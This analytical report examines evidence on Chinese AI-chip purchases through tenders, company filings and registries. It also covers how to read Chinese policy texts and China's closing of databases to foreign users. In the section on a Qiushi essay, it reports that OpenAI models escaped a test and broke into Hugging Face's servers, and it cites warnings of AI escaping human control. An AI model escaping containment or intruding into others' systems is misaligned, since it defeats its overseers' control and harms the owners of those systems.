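A tender can identify the manufacturer more clearly than the model. Tsinghua University asked for workstation graphics cards with 24,000 "CUDA cores", 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,700 gigabytes a second. CUDA is Nvidia's technology, so the university evidently wanted an Nvidia product, although it did not name one. The specifications resemble those of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. Tsinghua also required photographs and serial numbers, and said it would reject modified cards and those removed from other machines, so its staff clearly thought a supplier might offer them.

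In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, Cheung judges that procurement records suggest the controls "imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026". This is more restrained than Live in the Future's claim that the tenders prove China's AI infrastructure depends on American chips. Universities may have wanted H200s because they could not easily get them.

### Do a few dozen chips matter?

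Nvidia has responded to most of these findings by saying that few chips were involved. In 2024 it told Reuters that the chips in one set of tenders were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide", The Straits Times reported. In 2026 it told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", because China had millions of domestic chips to spare. Its spokesman John Rizzo added that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

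The PLA has requested more than a few dozen chips. Counting only records that name the H100, WireScreen found 58, and one request in CSET's documents was for sixteen chips. But nobody has established how many chips the PLA received, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of its use from their documents.

Nvidia is right that purchases of this size could not produce a leading model. Even if all 56 chips on C4ADS's list were H200s in one cluster, they would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, under the assumptions used for Inner Mongolia. Some of the chips are slower than H200s, and the 56 belong to several institutions in different cities.

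But military users may not need to train a leading model. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics argues that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt an existing Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. His argument is the better answer to Nvidia, because adapting a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train one from scratch. Other uses need even less computing power. In January 2024, according to WireScreen, a PLA cyber unit required servers with A100-class chips to run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

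Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* and is now at the American Enterprise Institute, disputes Nvidia's claim about domestic supply. He told Bloomberg that the PLA asks for Nvidia chips because they are better and Huawei does not make enough alternatives. The New York Times reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American policy could allow China to buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. That implies China would make fewer than half a million comparable chips.

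Even that would far exceed what the PLA's public requests appear to involve, so a national shortage cannot fully explain them. Quality and existing software are more convincing reasons. A laboratory that has written its programs for CUDA would have to adapt them for Huawei's chips, which may take more time than buying a domestic server would save.

### Nvidia's share of the market

IDC's estimate that Nvidia has 34% of Chinese AI-processor shipments could be right even if the company is effectively shut out of the data-centre market. The shipments could include chips that other companies resell, or less powerful cards that Nvidia can still sell.

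Demand for the permitted cards is large. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, according to The Business Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. But Nvidia reportedly expects to make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. Adding up orders would therefore overstate Nvidia's future share of the market.

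We cannot tell from tenders whether 34% is correct. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the largest buyers and can order chips without public tenders. State-owned carriers publish more of their purchases but are under pressure to choose Chinese hardware, so a count of public tenders could make Nvidia's share look too small. Searching by chip name could make it look too large if buyers name Nvidia's products more often than Huawei's. Supplier names don't reliably show which chips were bought either. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids from institutions on the Entity List since 2022, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia chips.

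Tenders can settle narrower questions, such as whether a particular institution sought restricted chips and how much it agreed to pay. Tenders for the H200 are especially informative because, unlike the A100 and H800, it was never freely available in China. A signed acceptance record for an H200 delivered to a Chinese university in 2025 would be strong evidence that the chip had entered the country without a licence. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* (2025) describes tenders that come close to that, and it also cites academic papers by researchers who had already used the chip. Those papers may not show that an H200 was in China, since researchers can rent one in another country.

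## What do Chinese company filings and registries add?

A tender document usually gives little information about a supplier beyond its name. Company registries, which cover both private and state-owned firms, help analysts work out who the supplier is. Listed companies' filings can also show what those companies have bought.

Company filings are usually more reliable than registry records. Firms supply much of the registry's information themselves, and few outsiders check it. A listed company's directors accept legal responsibility for false statements and major omissions in its filings, and auditors examine its annual accounts.

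### From a supplier's name to a network

WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examines 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University in Beijing, covering November 2025 to May 2026. During those months, the university awarded contracts for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and its RTX 5090 gaming card. The suppliers ranged from established firms to new ones with almost no history. WireScreen used owners, managers and shared identifiers to link them to other companies, many of which never appeared in the procurement records.

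This kind of tracing starts with the supplier's exact name. A published contract may also give an address, telephone number and bank, as ShanghaiTech University's server contract does for China Telecom. Analysts look up the name in the official registry, or in commercial databases such as Qichacha and Wind if they can still access them from abroad, to find the company's unified social credit code. This 18-character identifier stays the same when the company changes its name.

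A July notice in 中国证券报 (2026), the *China Securities Journal*, shows why the code is useful. The main shareholder of a solar-glass maker had changed its name and address and received a new business licence in Dongtai, a city in Jiangsu province. The shareholder's code still contains 320402, the number for a district of Changzhou, another city in the province. A search for only the new name could miss the shareholder's earlier records.

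The next step is to trace the supplier's shareholders. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) names Unigroup Guoxin as the winner of the state telecommunications institute's contract for four A100s. C4ADS used corporate records to identify the company's parent, the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup. In longer ownership chains, an analyst who looks only at the indirect stake can miss state control. If a state-owned company holds 60% of a holding company that holds 60% of a supplier, its indirect stake is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it can probably control the supplier because it has a majority at each level.

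Ownership records can also miss an important connection. Xiamen Yuanchou, an Nvidia partner that trades as Rithmax, is wholly owned by local government funds, according to The Wire China. Yet it registered telephone numbers that are also used by subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server maker on the Entity List. At least 22 inventors named in Rithmax's patent applications share names with inventors at another Inspur subsidiary, and the two companies use the same wording to market their servers.

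Changes to a company's registry entry can be as revealing as the current entry. In its earlier study of military suppliers, WireScreen found firms with a single employee that existed only to bid for one buyer's contracts, and that buyer was on the Entity List. Other suppliers switched in a day from food trading to selling GPUs, increased their capital 64-fold or changed owners around the time of tenders.

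### How much a connection proves

None of these signs is proof of wrongdoing, and most have innocent explanations. Two companies may share a telephone number because the same agent registered them, or an address because they rent offices in the same complex. Many people in China have the same name, so one shared director or inventor may be a coincidence. Registered capital includes money that owners have promised and can take years to pay, so a sudden increase may not bring in any money.

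Several connections between companies are more convincing than one. The Wire China found the same three inventors on patents from Changkuai, another Nvidia partner, and from Sugon and Nettrix, two server makers on the Entity List. Changkuai's website also used a licence number that the industry ministry had issued to Hygon, a chip company on the list. These connections are unlikely to be coincidental, but they do not establish who makes Changkuai's decisions.

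Investigators cannot always trace the companies involved in hardware deals. Reporters cited in TMTPost's *Two Listed Companies' Related Transactions* investigated a GPU order worth more than 2.7 billion yuan but could not find the middleman, a company less than a year old, at its registered address. C4ADS examined the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and concluded only that they "may have ties" to China.

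Even a complete network of company links would not show whether the chips arrived. WireScreen says its Tsinghua study draws no conclusion about whether the hardware was delivered or how the suppliers obtained it, but in the same announcement its chief executive refers to advanced hardware that "continues to reach" the university. The awards and company links support only the narrower claim that Tsinghua chose suppliers for these chips and that some of those suppliers also worked with military or blacklisted organisations.

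### A property developer's H800s

Filings can reveal much more about the computers. One project in Reuters' November 2026 review belonged to a venture of Damingcheng, a Shanghai-listed property developer. Baptista noted that a related service contract, originally worth 759 million yuan, had ended early. The Shanghai Stock Exchange had already asked about the contract, and Damingcheng's reply, *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), explains what happened.

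In 2024 Damingcheng took 44% of a new company that would own the equipment, while a state-owned group in Fujian province took 51%. The new company raised 180 million yuan from shareholders and 314 million from banks, and built a cluster of H800 chips. A Damingcheng subsidiary, Mingcheng Digital, agreed to pay 759 million yuan to use the cluster for 85 months. It then rented the cluster to China Unicom's Shanghai branch for 363 million yuan over 36 months. Adding the two contracts together would count the same chips twice.

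Both contracts ended on 31 January 2026 because Damingcheng sold its 44% stake. About 156 million yuan of the 759 million had fallen due by then. The buyer, another listed company, took over the work for China Unicom, so the early end does not mean the cluster closed.

Damingcheng did not disclose the number of chips, but it gave the cluster's peak speed as at least 1,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, or 2,000 with sparsity, a technique that lets chips skip some calculations. An H800 reaches about one petaflop without sparsity, so the cluster probably has around 1,000 chips. Some Chinese records imply two petaflops per chip and others only one, possibly because only some of the figures include sparsity.

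The owner rented the racks and spent 411 million yuan on fixed assets, or about 400,000 yuan per chip. The plans in Inner Mongolia and Hubei allowed only about 300,000 yuan per chip. Prices have changed since 2024, but the comparison gives another reason to doubt those budgets.

Revenue is a worse guide to the size of a cluster. Damingcheng's subsidiary Mingcheng Digital earned 112 million yuan from China Unicom in 2025, but Damingcheng reported only 15 million in computing revenue, because it recorded the difference between what the subsidiary earned and what the subsidiary paid for the cluster. Hengrun, another listed company, recorded its trade in computing products at full value and reported 1.67 billion yuan from computing in 2025, nearly all of it from trading. 恒润股份's *关于上海证券交易所对公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026) shows that the exchange questioned Hengrun too, asking for details of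 its ten largest customers and suppliers, including when they had registered and whether any company was both.

Damingcheng's auditor checked contracts, invoices and bank records, and asked the company's main customers to confirm their dealings with it. This makes the filing's account much stronger evidence than a local government's plan. But the auditor did not check where the chips came from, and the filing does not name the companies that supplied the servers. The cluster's owner was set up in 2024, after the United States had restricted the H800, but the servers could already have been in China.

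The filing also shows why a shared director is weak evidence of control. One of Damingcheng's supervisors sat on the board of the cluster's owner, which made the two companies related parties under stock-exchange rules, but the Fujian group held the majority. An analyst who relied on this overlap could have attributed the whole cluster to Damingcheng.

### The servers on Sharetronic's invoices

Tax invoices can identify hardware more precisely than company accounts do. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported on invoices from Sharetronic, a listed company in Shenzhen that sells and rents AI servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, Sharetronic had sold servers worth $92 million to a subsidiary, including 276 of one Super Micro model and 32 from Dell.

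The Super Micro model holds eight H100s or H200s, so 276 servers would contain 2,208 chips. That is about 40 times the 56 chips that C4ADS found in university contracts, and enough for 10²⁵ operations in about 131 days under the earlier assumptions. The invoices do not show which chips the servers contained or where Sharetronic got the servers, but every chip the model could hold was under US export controls at the time. The invoices also do not identify the final user, because the sale was between two parts of the same group.

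Sharetronic's later filings describe much larger sums but name few customers. In October 2026 it announced a five-year computing contract worth up to 37.5 billion yuan but withheld the client's name, citing business confidentiality. Yicai Global's *China's Sharetronic Data Secures USD5.6 Billion AI Computing Cloud Service Contract* (2026) reports that none of the money will count towards earnings until the client accepts the facilities. Sharetronic must first buy most of the hardware, so the contract is better evidence of expected demand than of chips already installed.

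Reporters at the financial news agency Cailian Press combined Sharetronic's filings with public company data for *算力大单上演“纸面狂欢”！多数合同“爽约”* (2026). They found that Sharetronic sold its 51% stake in a subsidiary, Maitabeisi (麦塔倍斯), in February to a company with one insured employee. In May, Sharetronic forecast 850 million yuan of business with Maitabeisi for the year, although Maitabeisi also had only one insured employee and its net assets were below 200,000 yuan. The reporters asked whether Sharetronic still had significant influence over Maitabeisi after removing it from its accounts, which is a reasonable question given these records, though they are not enough to answer it.

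### Contracts that came to little

A listed company has a strong reason to announce a computing contract early. Shares in Lanyun Technology doubled in eight trading days after it disclosed an order worth 3.7 billion yuan. Cailian Press reviewed computing contracts that listed companies had disclosed since 2023 and that were at least a year old. Sixteen companies had contracts worth more than 500 million yuan in total, and ten of them had at least one that ended early or never began. The count was not exhaustive, but it shows that it is risky to treat an announced contract as evidence of working computers.

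| Company | What it announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lianhua Holding | Purchase of 330 H800 servers | The supplier delivered 12 |
| Nongshang Environment | Contract worth 492 million yuan | Work stopped after the delivery of 64 servers |
| Hainan Huatie | Service contract worth 3.69 billion yuan | The contract ended within seven months |
| Lanyun Technology | Service contract worth 3.7 billion yuan | Work had not begun 18 months later |

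Penalties encourage companies to correct the record, though often after investors have reacted. China's securities regulator investigated Hainan Huatie for suspected disclosure violations. In November 2023, the regulator's Henan office ordered Lianhua to report on its computing business every month. Analysts can use such updates to find out what happened to an order, which they can rarely do with a university's award notice.

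Two companies under the same legal duty can also give conflicting accounts of a deal. In June 2026 Maixinlin, an aerospace-parts maker, agreed to buy servers worth 890 million yuan from Xingyun Technology. On 1 December both announced that the deal had collapsed. Wu (吴) (2026) describes their dispute over who had chosen the supplier that failed to deliver, in *8.9亿算力合同五个月遇“翻脸”，行业出清信号渐显*. Xingyun blamed a supplier that it said Maixinlin had designated, and Maixinlin denied designating any.

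By the end of October, Xingyun had provided serial numbers for 16 servers but had delivered none of them. A match in a warranty database, like the one Bloomberg found for Shanghai Shuoyao's rack, can confirm that a machine with that serial number exists, but the Maixinlin dispute shows that a seller can provide serial numbers without delivering the hardware.

### Model developers and missing customers

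The most useful filings on AI developers are the prospectuses they publish before selling shares. Zhipu and MiniMax, which develop large language models, included their spending on computing in the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong. Such figures cover chips that a developer rents without a public tender, including chips abroad.

Estimating how many chips the spending could rent requires a price. Mingcheng Digital agreed to pay about 108 million yuan a year for roughly 1,000 H800s. At that rate, a developer that spent 1 billion yuan a year could rent about 9,200. This estimate would be very rough because prices change quickly. Wu reports that one type of high-end foreign server rose from over 7 million yuan in June 2026 to 22 million by December. The estimate is also rough because the developer may use cheaper Chinese chips or include storage and other services in the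 total.

Private developers do not have to publish such accounts, so they tend to appear in filings only when a listed supplier mentions them. For example, the printing company Hongbo disclosed a computing contract with the model developer Baichuan and later disclosed its cancellation. A Hongbo representative told Cailian Press in 2025 that equipment already in place would go elsewhere. Analysts could therefore learn that Baichuan would not get compute from this contract, but not how much it had from other sources.

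Filings by listed companies also have gaps. Most companies that announce computing contracts replace the customer's name with a label such as "Company X". Companies can also withhold commercial secrets, as Damingcheng did in 2024 when it invested $12 million in an aircraft maker, though it later included the investment in its annual report. Chinese disclosure rules also exempt state secrets, so a defence supplier may omit a military customer or the value of its orders. The Wire China treats a concealed buyer in procurement records as a likely sign of a sensitive state organisation. That inference would be unsafe for filings, because companies routinely conceal ordinary commercial customers.

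## What can Chinese-language publications reveal, and how hard are they to read correctly?

An analyst who reads Chinese policy papers, journals and newspapers for opinions and priorities has to work out what the words mean and whose view they express.

### Ranking the sources

The party or the state runs many Chinese publications, but only some kinds of article in them consistently reflect the leadership's opinion, as The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains. Alice Miller, who analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990, sorts official sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. She and Paul Godwin describe the top of this scale in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of how Beijing signals during international crises. A statement by the party's general secretary outranks one by a minister, and a statement in the name of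 the Chinese government outranks one by the foreign ministry. Among the ministry's own statements, a spokesperson's answer at a press conference ranks lowest.

*People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, has a similar hierarchy of article types. "Editorial department articles" (本报编辑部文章) carry the most weight and are extremely rare. Editorials (社论) come next, followed by "commentator articles" (本报评论员文章). All three express the position of the party's Central Committee, unlike ordinary signed articles.

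Commentaries under certain pen names are quasi-authoritative. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* gives the example of Zhong Sheng (钟声), a *People's Daily* pen name that literally means "the sound of a bell" but sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". The newspaper's international staff appear to write these columns. Some are aimed partly at foreign readers. In 2025, for example, Zhong Sheng commentaries used American economic history to attack US tariffs, and the Lowy Institute judged that they were meant to influence debate inside the United States.

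Miller's scale is for diplomacy, but analysts can extend it roughly to AI:

| Source | Whose view it usually gives |
|---|---|
| Central party and state documents, leaders' speeches | The leadership's agreed position |
| Theory journals and military newspapers, such as *Qiushi* and *PLA Daily* | What the party or army wants its members to read, though sometimes only the author's opinion |
| Ministry think tanks | Specialists who advise officials |
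| Academic and military journal articles | The authors, within the limits of what they may publish |
| Company blogs and social media | One company or one person |

A high rank does not make a text more informative. Central documents are often vague, while a journal article may describe a specific fault in a system. Academics can also have more influence than their place in the table suggests. Singer and colleagues found that policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics.

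Personal posts have the least authority but can be the frankest. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his blog that he felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" in AI, because other companies would go on if he stopped. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates the post and reports that DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. The post is good evidence of Liu's views but weaker evidence of his company's. It is also not completely frank, since Liu cut short a passage about communism because he was worried about the censors.

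Ignoring these ranks can mislead readers about China's position. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down and for tighter export controls on China. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and the *Global Times* described it as a "Cold War script". Some foreign observers concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on AI safety. But the spokesperson's comment was a low-ranking official statement, and Miller does not count anything in the *Global Times* as authoritative, because it is a commercial paper that does not represent the views of its parent, *People's Daily*.

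For *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) also read the wider technology press and spoke to Chinese specialists. They found scepticism rather than rejection. Many writers doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown impractical, but some influential policy specialists were privately interested in the idea. They also point out that the official replies dealt mostly with Amodei's remarks about China, so they were poor evidence of what officials thought about slowing down.

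### Policy, argument or slogan

Policy documents usually name the body that issued them and the officials who must carry them out. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued "opinions" on spreading AI through the economy, a programme known as "AI+". The document has an official number and is addressed to every provincial government and central ministry. OODA Loop's *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* explains that officials treat "opinions" (意见) as directives, although the word sounds like advice in English.

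An author arguing for a policy has to give reasons and answer objections, which someone issuing an order seldom has to do. The easiest way to identify slogans is to search for the same words elsewhere. Experienced readers also look for what is new. For example, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* highlights a document that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 because it was the first to treat AI agents as a policy subject in their own right.

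Analysts can disagree about what a document means even when they agree that it is authoritative. Many commentators read the "AI+" opinions as a sign that Beijing prioritizes practical applications over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation journal, disputes this and traces a goal of "generalizable" intelligence back to the government's 2017 AI plan. The two readings are compatible, since a government can fund long-term research while pressing factories to use existing models. Analysts can't tell from the texts alone how much money or effort goes to each.

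Even a clear policy may be weak evidence of what happens afterwards. In an earlier review of military journals, CSET warned that strategic plans are poor indicators of AI development in practice and that critics may dismiss them as "cheap talk". It therefore studied articles by officers, engineers and academics who work on the technology.

### A warning in the party's theory journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an unusually direct warning about AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that people did not intend, and could even threaten human survival.

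Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports his assessment and adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Comparison with an earlier text supports Sheehan's judgement that the essay's language is significant. In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary called *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Its author mostly attributed the fears to other people, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks they are exaggerated. The November author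 states the danger directly, and in the journal itself.

Both texts also contain the same passage about creating laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. This is probably standard wording, so its appearance in November is weak evidence of any change in thinking. The sentence about human survival is more informative because it goes further than the July commentary.

Readers still have good reasons not to treat the essay as a statement of policy. The author quotes Xi Jinping several times, but not in support of the warning about survival. The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), has no job title or institution and may be a pen name. The author does not call for slower development, and suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

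*Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November in an article that reproduces almost the whole opening section of the essay. The editors therefore did not single out this passage, although the repetition could look like deliberate emphasis.

That September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also published an essay on the dangers of AI, but with different priorities. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, he was most concerned about deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks, and did not mention extinction. A serving minister's essay is a clearer guide to government priorities than one whose author outsiders cannot identify. Together the two essays suggest that party writers can now discuss loss of control openly, but not that it has become the leadership's main worry about AI.

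### What military researchers doubt

Articles that Chinese specialists write for one another can be much more critical than official plans. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles about military AI, published from 2020 to 2022, from CNKI, an academic database that China restricted for foreign readers in 2023. He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12.

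Most of the authors he cites believed the United States was ahead in military AI. In one article, researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy". Others worried that commanders would not trust recommendations they could not understand, or that an unreliable system might start or escalate a war.

Data was a particular concern. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others noted that China had not fought a war in more than four decades, so it had little combat data for training its systems. Exercises were a poor substitute because they lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. Several authors added that different parts of the PLA had trouble sharing the data they had.

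Some authors recommended new technology without admitting a weakness. Since criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted these recommendations as evidence of where the authors thought the PLA needed to improve. This is a sensible way to read a censored literature, but it could exaggerate the problems. An engineer who recommends research on better sensors may think the existing ones are bad, or may want funding to build new ones.

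Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence the PLA, and many of them may not know about its secret projects. Their articles also predate DeepSeek's best-known models, so they don't show what the PLA can do in 2026. But the authors' complaints about inadequate underwater sensors fit the PLA's later requests for software to recognise submarines.

### The H200 debate

Commentary is harder to interpret when an author describes a problem without proposing a solution. In their study of whether China should buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Wang and Delach illustrate the case for buying with a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview, which acknowledges that China lacked the computing power to train the largest models. But they also cite *People's Daily* interviews from that period as calling for Chinese chip designs and software. An author who admits a shortage may therefore be arguing for either self-reliance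 or imports.

Security was another objection to buying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its weaker H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. The next month *People's Daily* asked in a commentary how China could trust Nvidia without proof. Wang and Delach think this suspicion carried over to the H200.

They also write that the July interview was about the "China-eligible H200". They almost certainly mean the H20, since Washington did not agree to H200 sales until December. A reader who did not know the dates might conclude that *People's Daily* had dismissed the H200 as too weak.

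### Words with more than one meaning

通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but 通用 can also mean "general-purpose" or "in common use". In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined the term in hundreds of Chinese documents. They concluded that it usually referred to more broadly capable AI, which might be below, at or above human intelligence. They preferred to translate it as "general AI", because "AGI" suggests a machine that thinks like a person.

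The meaning of 通用 depends on context in *Qiushi*'s two texts. The July author uses 通用人工智能 for the AGI that Musk expects to escape human control. The November text uses 通用 once to describe AI as a general-purpose technology and once in a phrase about widely used open-source models. A search for 通用 would find all three, but only the July example is about AGI.

How a study translates its sources affects what it appears to have found. Hannas and colleagues described about 30 Chinese organisations whose work might lead to general AI through machine learning, research inspired by the brain, or devices that connect brains to computers. They also proposed a system for monitoring Chinese AI continuously. Baidu announced a research platform for general AI in 2017, and Alibaba's research academy said in 2021 that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. If "general" means "broadly capable",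 these statements are early evidence of interest in models like those that Chinese companies now release. If it means "human-level", they are much bolder.

安全 is even harder to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns harm from the system itself, while security often concerns attackers or the state. The November *Qiushi* article uses 安全 for both national security and the risk to human survival. Counting how often the word appears in policy documents would therefore be a poor measure of concern about AI escaping human control.

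The word also appears in the name of the AI body that Singer and colleagues studied. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before safety and "network" in place of "association".

Singer and colleagues' findings fit the Chinese name better. They found a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. Its listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua University. Several of its members tested models, but it did not appear to do so itself. Its leaders had credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. A reader who saw only the English name might expect an organisation like Britain's, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

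Translators also choose different words for the same idea. For "intelligence explosion", *Qiushi* uses 智能爆发, while an AI-assisted translation in The Business Times uses 智能爆炸, which contains the ordinary word for an explosion. A search for one term will miss the other. *Qiushi*'s term can also mean a "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers understand it in that looser sense. If *Qiushi*'s author meant a burst of progress, the passage need not refer to AI that rapidly improves itself.

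English terms can shift too. In September 2026 President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Chinese readers of a literal translation could now mistake an American statement about ordinary AI for one about machines far more intelligent than people. Analysts could make the same mistake with a Chinese reply that quotes the phrase.

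### Names and numbers

Organisation names are easy to mistranslate because many consist of ordinary words. In the July *Qiushi* commentary, OpenAI is 开放人工智能公司 ("Open Artificial Intelligence Company") and Hugging Face is 抱抱脸 ("hug-hug face"). Meta appears as “元”公司, which machine translation could render as the "Yuan" company, since 元 is also the Chinese currency unit. Yann LeCun's Chinese name, 杨立昆, could also be mistranslated, as "Yang Likun". Someone who searched the translation for "Meta" or "LeCun" might find nothing.

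Chinese bodies can also have several correct names. A CSET translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, gives two names for the internet regulator, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China. Each has a full and an abbreviated form in Chinese, for four in all. An analyst who searches for only one could miss many of the regulator's documents, and one who treats them as separate organisations would count the regulator more than once.

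Military units pose a different problem because they often appear under five-digit cover numbers instead of their real names. One example is the PLA's Unit 61398 (61398部队), which the American security company Mandiant linked to hacking in 2013. 部队 can mean "unit" or "troops", so machine translation might produce "61,398 troops". The PLA has also replaced many cover numbers during reorganisations, so an analyst following one unit over several years has to match its old and new numbers using addresses, telephone numbers or other records.

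### What software can do, and who checks it

Language models can do a first reading of thousands of pages, which greatly reduces the number of texts that a person has to read in full. They can translate and summarise the pages, find relevant passages that do not contain the exact search term, and apply a glossary of difficult names consistently.

Deciding what the translation means still takes a trained reader. For the *Qiushi* essay, that meant comparing it with earlier texts, separating Xi's words from the author's, and judging how much authority an unfamiliar byline carries. A language model can help with each task if someone thinks to ask. But someone reading a fluent summary may not realize they need to ask, because stock phrases and new claims appear in the same confident English.

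Few people in the West study Chinese-language publications on AI. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues found almost no data-driven Western research on China's path to general AI, especially research using Chinese-language sources. In 2024 Bresnick noted that Chinese strategists had published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on AI in warfare, and that English-speaking experts had generally studied them too little.

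Several translation projects help fill the gap, and the best ones also add context about the source. CSET describes the organisation that issued a document, names the translator and editor, and links to an archived copy of the Chinese. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the standing of each source in its Interpret: China project. One entry notes that *People's Daily* uses a particular pen name for authoritative commentaries, which most foreign readers would not know.

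Other translators let readers check difficult translation choices. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily gives both "loss of control" and "spiralling out of control" for one phrase in an article about US-China relations. Sinocism's translation of the State Council's "AI+" opinions puts the Chinese beside the English. This is useful because translators differ even on the title. CSET calls the programme an "Initiative", while others call it an "Action".

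Careful translation can be slow. CSET's translation of *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), the internet regulator's rules for using AI in government, is dated 30 July 2026, more than nine months after the original came out on 10 October 2025. Newsletters are faster. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* appeared on the night the State Council released the policy. For untranslated documents, zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* offers English summaries in its index of 40 official texts from 2017 to 2026. An analyst can learn from a summary that a policy exists, but has to read the Chinese before relying on a particular phrase.

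## What has China closed to foreign readers, and what does that do to the evidence?

Foreign readers can still open many Chinese tender documents, including the 2026 university notices behind Reuters' reports on Nvidia chips. But since 2022 they have lost access to important company and academic databases, and about half of China's government websites do not load in most other countries. When their findings change, analysts therefore have to ask whether China has changed or only their access to sources.

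### How the databases closed

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began enforcing reviews of large data exports in September 2022. Several databases then shut out foreign readers, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Qichacha, which analysts used to look up the owners and managers of Chinese companies, began requiring a Chinese phone number. Its rival Tianyancha became inaccessible from outside mainland China.

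Wind, a financial data company, cut off overseas clients from its registry database, which covers more than 200 million enterprises. Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) cites more than ten overseas users who said they could still use Wind's other data. But some think tanks and research firms reportedly could not renew their subscriptions at all.

The academic database CNKI, which holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, restricted foreign access on 1 April 2023. It closed its theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data to foreign users but left its main collection of journals open, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Victor (2024) reports in *China’s Thickening Information Fog* that CNKI restored some access in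 2024, but some journals related to national security remained closed. Someone repeating Bresnick's study of Chinese articles on military AI might now have access to many journals but not the most relevant ones.

In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies had helped prompt the restrictions by alarming senior Chinese officials. The studies used public Chinese data on sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between the military and private organisations. According to Taipei Times (2023), the newspaper named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as sources of these studies. CSET replied that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, and that the loss would not stop its work.

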